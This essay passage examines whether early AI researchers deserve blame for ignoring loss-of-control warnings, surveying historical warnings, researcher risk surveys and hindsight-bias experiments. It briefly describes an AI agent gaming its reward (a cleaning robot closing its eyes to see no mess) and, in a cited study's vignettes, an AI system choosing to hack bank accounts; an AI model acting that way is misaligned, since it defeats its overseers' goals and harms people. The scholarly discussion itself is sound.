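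In January 2015, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and an accompanying list of research priorities discussed the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems. After that, it would be hard for any of them to say that nobody had raised the subject with him, though a signature doesn't prove that he read the list or was worried by it.

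Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal two months later. He said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it. Russell later replied that AI researchers were more like people who planned to move humanity to Mars without considering what it would breathe there. Russell's comparison was better because Ng and his colleagues were trying to build the more capable machines that could cause the problem.

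Ng's objection lost much of its force in June 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They set aside superintelligence and wrote about accidents with systems that people could already imagine building. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices:

- It may knock over a vase because going straight through it is quicker.
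- If it gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may learn to close its eyes.
- It can't ask a person to check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- It should experiment with mopping techniques, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The robot that closes its eyes illustrates the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory, 56 years later. Unlike Wiener, Amodei and his colleagues proposed experiments for each problem, which a graduate student could start right away. They gave no probability of catastrophe, and people could see the point of the work without expecting one.

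### What researchers came to expect

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues began surveying people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked what would happen in the long run if machines became better than people at every task. The median answer gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the same question was again 5% in a much larger survey in 2023, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of those respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

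Only about one in five of the people invited to the 2016 survey replied, and a smaller share did in 2023. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, which would skew the results. The answers also varied oddly with the wording of the question. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways it could happen. Many researchers were probably expressing rough unease instead of calculating a probability.

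Even so, the surveys matter for blame. If a typical machine-learning researcher in 2016 gave a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction, a colleague who ignored the possibility could no longer say that the whole profession thought it far-fetched. But nobody surveyed researchers about this in 1986, so we can't use the surveys to judge what they thought then.

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress, unlike those of the 1960s, which overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd was more bullish than most but also expected too little. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath,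 a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Todd's findings show that correcting for old mistakes can cause new ones. Researchers who had learned from Simon and Minsky's mistakes to expect slow progress were worse at predicting the 2020s as a result, though the lesson was sensible given the evidence of the 1970s. Todd scored predictions about things like revenue and test results, so his findings don't show that people also underestimate the chance of catastrophe.

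### Four tests of a usable warning

A warning is of practical use to a researcher only if it meets four conditions. It must describe a specific harm and how it would come about, and it must be credible on the evidence of the time. The researcher must know of it, and it must point to something they could do. Warnings about loss of control met different combinations of these conditions at different times.

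| Date | Specific? | Credible then? | Known to the researcher? | Pointed to an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in Samuel's case | Barely |
| 1972 | Partly | Opinion was divided | Yes, to the ten at Lake Como | Yes, on a small scale |
| 1986 | Not about neural networks | Weakly | No good evidence | No |
| 2009 | Yes | Most experts doubted it | To some | Yes, research |
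| 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the leading figures | Yes, in detail |

In 1960 Wiener could point to a real program that had surprised its maker, but his example of a war machine was hypothetical. He told people to be sure of the purpose they gave a machine, and nobody had a technique for doing that. Samuel took the warning seriously enough to publish a reply, but he missed its strongest point. This was an error of reasoning, of a kind that people often make in good faith.

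The group at Lake Como has less of an excuse, because its members wrote the list of dangers themselves. They said little about how most of the harms would happen, but they had thought of precautions that would have cost little, such as auditing programs. Then they signed a statement in which they called for none of these precautions. It would be unfair to blame all ten equally, because Michie kept trying afterwards and the others mostly didn't.

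By 1986 the warnings had become less useful to someone in Hinton's position. Good's date of 1978 had passed without an intelligence explosion. The period he later estimated, 1984 to 2004, had only just begun, but the computers of the time made that estimate look far-fetched. Samuel had named self-adjusting networks as the possible exception to his argument, but thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build one as complex as a brain. A researcher could not have learned from Turing, Wiener or Good how to publish backpropagation more safely. Weizenbaum's charge about military money and surveillance does better on all four tests.

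Omohundro's mechanism was precise, but he was describing systems that plan ahead to reach a goal, while the neural networks of 2009 recognised handwriting and speech. A researcher who accepted the AAAI panel's scepticism was relying on the best available authority, but he would have had to ignore the panel's advice to study the problem if he thought nobody needed to. Legg can't use the panel as an excuse, because his answers to Kruel in 2011 show that he rated the danger much higher than its members did.

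In 2016 leading researchers clearly had a warning they could act on, at least about accidents with systems that pursue the wrong goal. Amodei and his colleagues, some of whom worked in the same Google research group as Hinton, explained the problem in the ordinary language of machine learning and proposed experiments that anyone in the field could run. They didn't ask anyone to stop building neural networks. It is fair to ask a leading researcher who did nothing after that why he didn't help or send a student to help. But by 2016 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had already done most of the work that would win them the Turing Award.

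## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of negligence and blame

Anyone who reads Wiener's or Good's warnings today knows that machine learning succeeded. That knowledge makes the warnings stand out from the many forecasts that proved wrong, and it can make it seem that a sensible researcher in 1986 would have taken them seriously. Psychologists have studied this effect for about fifty years. Their experiments show how much people's judgments shift once they know the outcome, though they can't establish what Hinton should have foreseen.

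### A war in Nepal and a trip to China

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't learn how it ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Fischhoff told a second group that the British had won, and they said the chance had been about 57%. He told a third group that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory a higher chance than the first group did. All three groups had read the same account, which can't have pointed clearly to both results.

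Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. People who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Chairman Mao remembered thinking the meeting was likely, according to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016).

Roese and Vohs's 2012 review, *Hindsight bias*, divides the bias into three parts. People misremember what they predicted, they come to see the event as having been likely or even inevitable, and they believe they could have foreseen it. One cause is that people look for a story that makes sense of what happened and recall the facts that fit it. If the story comes easily to mind, they mistake that ease for a sign that the event was always likely. The bias also comes from wanting the world to be orderly and wanting to avoid blame.

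The Nixon experiment is a reason to trust what AI pioneers said at the time, such as Hinton's 2015 forecast, more than what they remember now. Bengio recently said he had long expected a loss of control, which is the kind of memory hindsight could produce.

Hindsight bias is usually modest. Psychologists often measure it with *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average *d* of about 0.39. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knew the outcome would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61% of the time. A bias of this size can still reverse the verdict in a close case.

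### Floods, therapists and judges

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on the Hand formula. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates watch slides and listen to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth its cost if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

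One group watched a planning meeting held before the city decided whether to hire the operator. Only 6 of these 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The others watched a trial held after the city had decided against it to save money and a flood had damaged a bakery. They heard the same evidence from six witnesses, and the judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. Of these 51 students, 29 (57%) held the city responsible for making the choice that most of the first group had favored.

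The people at the meeting had decent evidence for their judgment. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and it had never risen as high as the new bridge, so a flood would also have required something to block the water. Even so, they may have been the ones who got it wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that people may underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet. Another possible explanation of the result is that a trial makes people want to blame someone, whatever they think of the odds, which would be no better for defendants.

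American courts may hold a therapist responsible for failing to protect people from a dangerous patient. Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, had 297 local residents read about therapists with such patients. Some read that the patient became violent, some read that he didn't, and the rest read no ending. Residents who knew of the violence were the most likely to call the therapist negligent. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable. They judged the therapist more harshly than even the residents who read no ending, so leniency after a peaceful ending can't explain the whole difference.

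Labine and Labine also cite an estimate from a 1991 review of hindsight research that as many as 18% to 27% of people may change their decision because they know the outcome, when the event has happened and the task is unfamiliar. Deciding what a neural network researcher should have known in 1986 is an unfamiliar task for nearly everyone.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges with one to eight years of trial experience, and told only some of them what harm had followed. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that the judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

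The judges showed hindsight bias when they considered whether the specific harm that had occurred was foreseeable, but not when they considered whether some harm was foreseeable. A critic who says that AI researchers should have expected *some* misuse of their work may therefore be less prone to the bias than one who says they should have expected voice-cloning fraud. However, Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the two groups of judges understood the general question differently, since those who knew the outcome would naturally have had that outcome in mind.

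*Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* reports a partly different result. The researchers gave 235 psychiatrists cases of suicidal or homicidal patients and told half of them that a suicide or killing had followed soon after the patient's release. Those psychiatrists estimated the risk as higher, but they were no more likely to say that the treatment had fallen below the standard of care. Perhaps they could separate the two questions because their profession has rules for assessing such patients, and they could check whether the doctor had followed them. AI had no comparable standard of care in 1986, so people have to judge carelessness mainly by how large the risk seems, and hindsight distorts that estimate.

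Hindsight bias also affects patent law, according to *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review. A patent court has to decide whether an invention would have been obvious to skilled people before anyone made it, which is much like asking whether researchers should have expected neural networks to work.

### From a bad outcome to blame

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń trace step by step how an outcome changes blame. Their ten experiments, with 2,043 people, are the largest set on this question. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose their hypotheses after seeing the results.

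Five of the experiments use a story about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection before, but this year she thinks there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low and the workers enjoy their kitchens. In the other, a sudden downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods a house, killing a worker and his two children.

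In the first experiment, 169 Americans each read one version. They then rated how likely a flood had been, whether Ms Russel had good reasons to expect none, whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (Kneer and Skoczeń's measure of negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. People who read about the deaths gave harsher ratings on every question, with *d* values of 0.66 for the likelihood of a flood, 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment. A randomly chosen reader of the tragic version would blame her more than a randomly chosen reader of the happy one about 69% of the time.

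Kneer and Skoczeń then checked whether people who agreed about the risk and about Ms Russel's negligence also blamed her about equally, whichever ending they had read. If so, the ending probably affects blame by changing those two judgments. The results mostly fitted this pattern. People who read the ending with the flood thought that Ms Russel had had weaker reasons to feel safe, so they thought that she should have noticed the danger and blamed her more. Once Kneer and Skoczeń took these judgments into account, the ending had no significant effect of its own on blame.

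The mistake is in the first step, where people forget how the risk looked before the rain. The later steps are reasonable. If a flood really was more likely, Ms Russel was more careless to ignore it, and a more careless person deserves more blame.

By contrast, only about a third of the effect on punishment came through judgments of probability and negligence, and the rest came directly from the deaths. Many people evidently think a person should be punished more when a tragedy results, even if the person was no more careless. People who say that AI researchers should "pay" for a disaster may be thinking more of punishment than of blame, so the outcome will probably have a large effect on their judgment.

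This kind of analysis can't prove which judgment came first. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, starting with probability and ending with punishment, and some may have kept their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. The psychologist Mark Alicke has proposed that people often see a bad outcome, want to blame somebody, and then exaggerate that person's negligence to justify the blame. Kneer and Skoczeń's figures alone don't rule this out.

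### Why a side-by-side comparison matters

A difference between two groups does not by itself show that either group is biased, because people may sincerely believe that a risk was greater if the harm occurred. To test this, Kneer and Skoczeń asked 84 people to read both versions of the story, with one farmer called Ms Russel and the other Ms Miller, and to rate the two women side by side.

A teacher marking essays illustrates this reasoning. Suppose she reads two copies of the same essay a month apart and gives the neatly written one a higher mark than the scrawled one. If she then sees the copies together and gives them the same mark, she evidently doesn't think handwriting should count, and it had influenced her in a way she herself rejects. If she still preferred the neat copy, handwriting would be part of what she means by a good essay.

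When people compared the two farmers, the outcome effect fell from 0.70 to 0.49 for blame and from 1.18 to 0.63 for punishment. Some effect on blame remained because a minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more. Over 60% blamed both farmers equally, and about 80% gave them nearly the same probability of a flood, but only 49% gave them the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the outcome effect on probability, negligence and blame is a bias by people's own standards. They think punishment is meant to depend partly on the outcome, although people who see only one case give the outcome too much weight.

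They repeated all five experiments with a story about John, who tests a newly repaired car by speeding through a junction that is usually deserted. In one version he injures another driver. When people compared the two versions, 86% thought John deserved equal blame in both, and 48% thought he deserved equal punishment.

Kneer and Machery had found much the same thing with a version of Nagel's bath example. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old boy beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, and Beth's is still standing where she left him. Among 196 people who each read about one mother, those who read about Anna judged her more harshly than those who read about Beth judged Beth. Of 95 people who read about both, the great majority thought the mothers were equally to blame.

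The comparison is an imperfect test. People who read about two identical farmers may rate them equally because they can guess what a consistent person would say. Their agreement also shows only that most people think outcomes shouldn't count, and some philosophers reply that an outcome can be evidence of how large the risk was. But critics of AI researchers usually see only one story. They can't compare the Hinton whose networks succeeded with an identical Hinton whose networks failed, so they judge in the situation where the bias is strongest.

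### When people are told how careful someone was

Most experiments on outcomes leave out what precautions the person took, which a real critic ought to ask about. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, used a story about Cynthia, who drives through a big pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to. In one version the pile has sticks in it, and in the other two children are hiding there and the car kills them.

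When the story gave no hint of how careful Cynthia was, 36 of 42 people wanted no punishment if she hit sticks, while 30 of 40 wanted at least a year in jail if she hit the children. Nobes and Martin described Cynthia to other participants as blameless, negligent or reckless. When the children died, 80% wanted to jail her for at least a few weeks if she was negligent or reckless, compared with 34% if she was blameless. When she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks, 5% did.

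Ratings of blame depended much more on whether Cynthia had been negligent than on what was in the leaves. People who were told nothing about how she had driven blamed her about as much as people who had read that she was negligent. Readers seem to assume that someone was careless when a story doesn't mention care. Accounts of early AI research rarely mention what the researchers did to think about the dangers, so many readers probably assume that they were careless too.

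Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested this further with a story about a man called Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. The dead man is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had come to fetch some of her things. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 300 participants gave Garmess two points more punishment on average if he had killed the boyfriend. Nearly all of that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how negligent participants thought he was. Each extra point of perceived negligence was associated with about three-quarters of a point more blame.

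A second experiment, with 241 people, is a useful test of Alicke's idea that people blame first and find reasons afterwards. In some versions Garmess has no weapon and just calls out, which startles the man on the stairs. The man is either the boyfriend, who falls and dies, or the burglar, who runs away unhurt. Participants gave Garmess little blame in either case, and the difference was not significant. When he had a bat or a gun, they blamed him considerably more if the boyfriend died. If a death were enough to make people look for someone to blame, they should also have blamed him more for the boyfriend's death when he was unarmed.

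Outcomes seem to increase blame mainly when people already see some carelessness. If an AI researcher can show that he took reasonable care, people might not blame him much even after a catastrophe. But if he was slightly careless, a catastrophe would make that carelessness look much greater than it was.

### Ways of reducing the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier researchers tried to eliminate hindsight bias by telling people about it, urging them to try harder, and rewarding unbiased answers, but none of this worked. Careful thought may even strengthen the bias. According to Oeberst and Goeckenjan, it comes from the effort to explain why something happened, and it fades when people are too busy to look for an explanation. A thorough history of deep learning that presents a direct path from backpropagation to ChatGPT is therefore likely to produce hindsight bias in its readers.

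Kneer and Skoczeń compared three more promising remedies:

- Participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned the ending, and then answered all the questions.
- They read both possible endings, and then learned which one had happened.
- They learned that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The results for the flood story appear below as values of *d*, so a smaller number means that the outcome made less difference.

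| What participants saw | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One ending, no remedy | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both farmers side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Own estimate of the risk first | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Expert's figure of 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first was the weakest of the three methods. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the flood and speeding stories, it made no significant difference to judgments of negligence or blame. People who have just written down a low probability apparently revise it readily when they hear about the deaths.

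Kneer and Skoczeń judged that the expert's figure worked best. It removed the significant differences in probability and negligence and left only a small one in blame. But more than half of the participants said afterwards that the chance of a flood had been higher than 5%, even though they had just read the expert's figure.

However, reading both endings worked about as well as the expert's figure. In the speeding story, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame when people read both endings, but it still did when they were given the expert's figure. In Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial, the judge reminded some jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to imagine how things might have turned out differently, but this made little difference. Of these jurors, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who heard no such advice. The most likely reason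 is that Kneer and Skoczeń wrote out the other ending, whereas the judge left the jurors to imagine one, and many probably didn't.

### What an expert could say about AI

An expert can help in Ms Russel's case because the question is narrow. Rivers have records, and "a flood here this year" means the same thing to everyone. To do the same for an AI researcher, an expert would have to specify a particular harm, a date by which it might happen, and how much the researcher's own decision changed the chance of it.

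The figure would have to predate the outcome. An expert estimating in 2026 how dangerous neural networks looked in 1986 knows what happened next, just as the jurors knew about the flood. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time, but they admit that this can't work in very famous cases. AI is one of the most famous cases, and a competent expert who doesn't know how it turned out would be hard to find.

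Estimates that people wrote down at the time avoid this problem. Legg gave some in 2011, and since 2016 surveys have asked machine-learning researchers about outcomes as bad as extinction. Nothing comparable exists for 1986. The closest is Michie's 1972 questionnaire, in which some computer scientists called the risk "substantial", but that would not help a jury much.

Experts would also have to agree, or each side would call one who supported its case. Hinton and LeCun, for instance, would give very different probabilities of human extinction from AI. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that an expert's number influences judgments of guilt so much that courts should be careful whose number they use, and suggest that it should match the scientific consensus. There is no such consensus on the dangers of AI, so using a single figure would replace hindsight bias with the bias of whoever chose the expert.

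A more honest method would be to give a range for the risk and check whether the verdict changes within it. If a researcher seems careless whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the disagreement among experts doesn't matter much. If he seems careless only at the top of the range, critics should admit that their case depends on a probability nobody knew.

Reading both endings is the easiest remedy to use because it requires no numbers. Suppose that support vector machines had kept beating neural networks, that nobody had made graphics chips powerful enough for deep learning, and that Hinton had retired in 2010 as a respected professor whose research was out of fashion. Would anyone blame him for failing to think about superintelligence in 1986? If not, part of the blame he gets now comes from his success. A fair critic should also imagine worse endings, because considering only harmless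 ones biases the judgment in his favor.

### Experiments on AI developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people assign blame when AI does harm. They gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system steals money by hacking into bank accounts. In the first study, a user asks the system only to make money, and the system chooses the method. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the result, at 68 compared with 38 for the user.

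The fourth study, with 159 participants, added the company that developed the system. In one version, the user ordered the theft. The company had found in testing that its system could attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants blamed the user most, but thought the company was best placed to foresee the harm, even though it was further from the theft than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect developers to know more about their systems than anyone else does. They add that this foresight may be general, in that the company could know somebody might attack a bank without being able to predict this particular theft.

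In the other version, the user asks only for money, and the company never ran the tests. Participants judged the company about as severely for skipping the tests as for ignoring the results. Many people seem unwilling to accept ignorance as an excuse from a developer who could easily have checked. But the user's intentions also differed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the tests. Mentioning the company also made participants judge the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI.

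We can learn little from these findings about early researchers, who had no finished system to test. Every version also ends in theft, so we can't tell how participants would have judged the same company if nothing had gone wrong.

No published experiment appears to test hindsight bias in judgments of AI researchers directly. Designing one would be fairly simple. Experimenters could describe a scientist's work in 1986, the warnings in print and the state of computers at the time, and then tell some participants that the method led to dangerous machines, others that it led nowhere, and others nothing. Finding participants who don't already know the outcome would be harder, so the experimenters might have to disguise neural networks as an invented technology, much as Fischhoff chose a war that few of his students had heard of.

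## When the outcome is evidence of what could be foreseen

Suppose a friend buys a used car, and the engine fails a week later. You suspect the seller knew something was wrong. Your reasoning is sound, because engines that are about to fail often make odd noises and the seller had been driving the car for years. It looks like hindsight bias because you are using the outcome to judge what somebody knew beforehand.

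The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that people who know an outcome are often right to think it was more foreseeable than they would otherwise have thought. If he is right, critics of early AI researchers can treat the success of neural networks as some evidence that it was foreseeable. How much weight they should give it depends on how well they already know the evidence the researchers had.

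### What an outcome can reveal

We can learn from an outcome about evidence we haven't seen. Hedden discusses an experiment in which people judged a railway company after reading expert testimony and an official finding that its track was hazardous. Long-time employees would also have seen many things that a briefing couldn't convey. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment makes it more likely that the employees had noticed signs of trouble.

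Even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a person analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%, and she thinks they are equally likely to be right. She then learns that an exposed person did get the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, her confidence in the first version should rise from 50% to 99.9%. The outcome gives her a much better idea of what her original data support.

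People already accept the same inference in reverse. If a good statistician tells you that your data strongly support a link with cancer, you become more confident that the link exists. In probability theory, if learning A makes B more likely, then learning B makes A more likely. So if you would trust the statistician, learning that the link exists should make you more confident that your data supported it.

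In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Aaron Bronfman considers the objection that it is unfair to judge people by something they couldn't have known, and reaches a conclusion much like Hedden's. An examiner may use a calculator to find the right answer to a sum that a pupil had to do by hand, without blaming the pupil for having no calculator. An outcome is a much less reliable guide than a calculator, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion.

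The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, had already made a similar argument about courts. He describes two urns of 100 balls, one with 75 red and 25 black, the other with 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn, draws a ball, shows it to one group of people and puts it back. A second group, who didn't see the ball, should think there is a 50% chance it was red. The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everyone. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the second group should revise its estimate of what the first group saw:

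0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The private draw is like a manufacturer's safety test. If a microwave oven blows up in a customer's flat, it becomes more likely that others blew up in the company's laboratory.

Sanchirico sets two conditions. The people we are judging must have been in a position to know about the danger, and they must now be unable or unwilling to tell us everything they knew. If a court could find out all of it by other means, the explosion would add no evidence. An AI company that keeps its test results private may meet both conditions, so a disaster with its system would be a good reason to suspect that it had seen warning signs. But if a professor published his results in 1986, a disaster decades later would be very weak evidence of what he had privately observed.

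### How much to revise

Suppose that some danger came about, and we want to know how likely it was on the evidence available earlier. We think that evidence made it either 50% or 5% likely, and both figures seem equally plausible. Before we take the outcome into account, our best estimate is the average:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

The danger was ten times as likely to come about if the higher figure was right. Learning that it did come about therefore multiplies the odds on the higher figure by ten, from 1 to 1 up to 10 to 1. Our estimate becomes:

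10/11 × 50% + 1/11 × 5% ≈ 46%

Now suppose we have studied the record and are 95% sure of the lower figure, so our estimate starts at about 7%. The outcome raises the odds on the higher figure from 1:19 to 10:19, and our estimate to about 21%. The table shows how the result depends on where we start.

| Sure of the 5% figure beforehand | Estimate beforehand | Estimate afterwards | Sure of the 5% figure afterwards |
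|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | 46% | 9% |
| 80% | 14% | 37% | 29% |
| 95% | 7% | 21% | 66% |
| 99% | 5.5% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Knowing the record reduces how much we should learn from hindsight, but only if we know it very well. Someone who is 80% sure that the danger looked small should revise their estimate by 23 points, more than someone who has no idea. Someone who is 95% sure should seriously doubt their verdict but not reverse it, because the lower figure is still more likely than not. For someone who is 99% sure, the outcome hardly matters.

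A critic who uses this reasoning has to use it when things go well too. If the danger had not occurred, the estimate of 27.5% should have fallen to about 21%.

The success of neural networks is some evidence that Hinton and Bengio read the early results better than the people who doubted them, so it is a little harder for them to say that nobody could have expected such powerful machines. But the networks also needed fast chips and huge datasets, and the experiments of 1986 revealed little about whether anyone would supply those. An outcome is weaker evidence of what the earlier results supported when it depended heavily on later events.

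### Whether the experiments still show a bias

Hedden's argument is a problem for the way psychologists usually measure hindsight bias, which is to tell two groups about different endings and compare their answers. In the example above, people who learned of a disaster should say 46% and people who learned of a lucky escape should say 21%, so an experimenter would find a 25-point gap even though nobody had made a mistake. Sanchirico similarly objects that the mock jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment could reasonably have assumed that the city, which had built and operated the bridge, knew more about its dangers than they had heard.

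Hedden allows that people may revise their estimates too far, or revise them because they want a tidy story or to feel clever. But he warns that attempts to rid jurors of hindsight bias could make their judgments less accurate. Maggie Wittlin likewise argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision.

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replies in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) that psychologists often know about these legitimate uses of outcomes and design their studies accordingly, and he concludes that there is still ample evidence of bias. Earlier research partly supports him. Sanchirico notes that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey wrote in 1988 that an outcome may properly affect what we believe a decision-maker knew, and that they tried to rule this out in their experiments. Sanchirico doubts that they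 entirely succeeded. Participants in several of the experiments had a doctor's statistics, but they could still assume that the doctor knew more about the patient.

Kneer and Skoczeń reject what they call the "Rationality View" because most people who compared the two strawberry farmers side by side gave them nearly the same chance of a flood. This is weaker evidence against Hedden than it seems. If both farmers had the same evidence, it supported the same estimate for both, so a perfectly rational reader would also give them equal figures. A reader who sees only the flooded farm has different information and may reasonably give a higher figure. The comparison does count against the idea that readers imagine unseen warning signs at the flooded farm, since they could have imagined them for that farmer and not the other.

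Readers learned from the story that nobody had seen the downpour coming, so the flood reveals very little about what Ms Russel could have known. They still thought her reasons to feel safe were weaker, which is better evidence that they made a mistake.

Kneer and Skoczeń think the expert's figure of 5% worked because it corrected a bias. Hedden could say instead that readers who knew the figure could learn nothing more from the flood about how likely it had been.

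The philosopher Kevin Dorst has extended Hedden's argument to people's memories of their own opinions. After President Biden's disastrous debate in 2024, many pundits said they had worried about his age for a long time. Dorst argues that they may have been reasonable to think so, even if they had said little about it before. People are often unsure exactly how confident they are. If a pundit also trusts his own judgment, he should think that his earlier opinion, whatever it was, probably leaned towards the truth. Learning the truth should therefore raise his estimate of how worried he had been. In symbols:

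E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e))

where P(e) is his earlier confidence in the event e, and E is his best estimate of that confidence.

Sanchirico defends using outcomes to judge what other people knew, but thinks it irrational to use them to work out what you yourself would have thought without them. Dorst also faces the objection that if the pundit said 60% before the debate and now remembers 75%, his memory is simply wrong. Dorst can answer that the 60% may have been a clumsy expression of what the pundit thought. But Dorst grants that people who know exactly what they believed should not revise it. An AI pioneer who remembers having worried for years may therefore be honest, and even reasonable, but still mistaken.

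### The warnings that came true

People whose forecasts fail often say that the evidence misled them. Bronfman answers with the example of a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. If it lands heads ten times in a row, it could still be fair, but a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this. Similarly, a forecaster who is repeatedly right is probably good at reading the evidence.

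A correct forecast is evidence of foresight only if we choose the forecaster before we see the results. If 1,024 people each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them is certain to be right, even if none has any skill. It would be a mistake to pick her out afterwards and credit her with foresight. Many famous warnings are known to us because people picked them out in much the same way, after they had come true.

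On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, so people later asked whether the commanders had been negligent. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) explained in *Pearl Harbor* that the signals of an attack on Hawaii had been hard to pick out from the many that pointed elsewhere. History News Network recounts that some warnings concerned the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, which Japan did attack, while others concerned Siberia and the Panama Canal, which it did not. The Panama Canal came up most often, so an officer who simply counted warnings in November 1941 would have sent reinforcements there. Investigators could dismiss the Panama warnings as noise only after the attack.

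Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the experiment about the war in Nepal, recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. He credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise. The 9/11 Commission also quoted her, and its *Foresight-and Hindsight* says that hindsight shows the actual course of events so clearly that everything else becomes harder to see.

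Writers on AI quote Wiener and Good far more often than the people who raised false alarms in the same years. If we know about a warning only because it came true, its accuracy is no evidence that it was well founded, because we would have heard of it whether its author reasoned well or was lucky.

Reassurances are also remembered selectively. People remember Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" because he was wrong, but hardly anyone collects the dismissals that turned out to be right. A researcher who ignored a warning about computers in 1986 looks foolish partly because we have forgotten how often it was sensible to ignore such warnings.

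### A fairer count

A fair critic would sample from all the warnings of a period, including the false alarms, and ask what share came true. He should choose the dates and publications before checking what happened. He should also record what each warning predicted, and by when, so that he can't later reinterpret a vague one as correct.

Suppose he finds 200 warnings about new technology and 10 of them came true, or 5%. He could then sort them by something that readers could have noticed at the time, such as whether the author explained how the harm would happen:

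- Of 20 warnings with a detailed explanation, 4 came true, or 20%.
- Of 180 without one, 6 came true, or about 3%.

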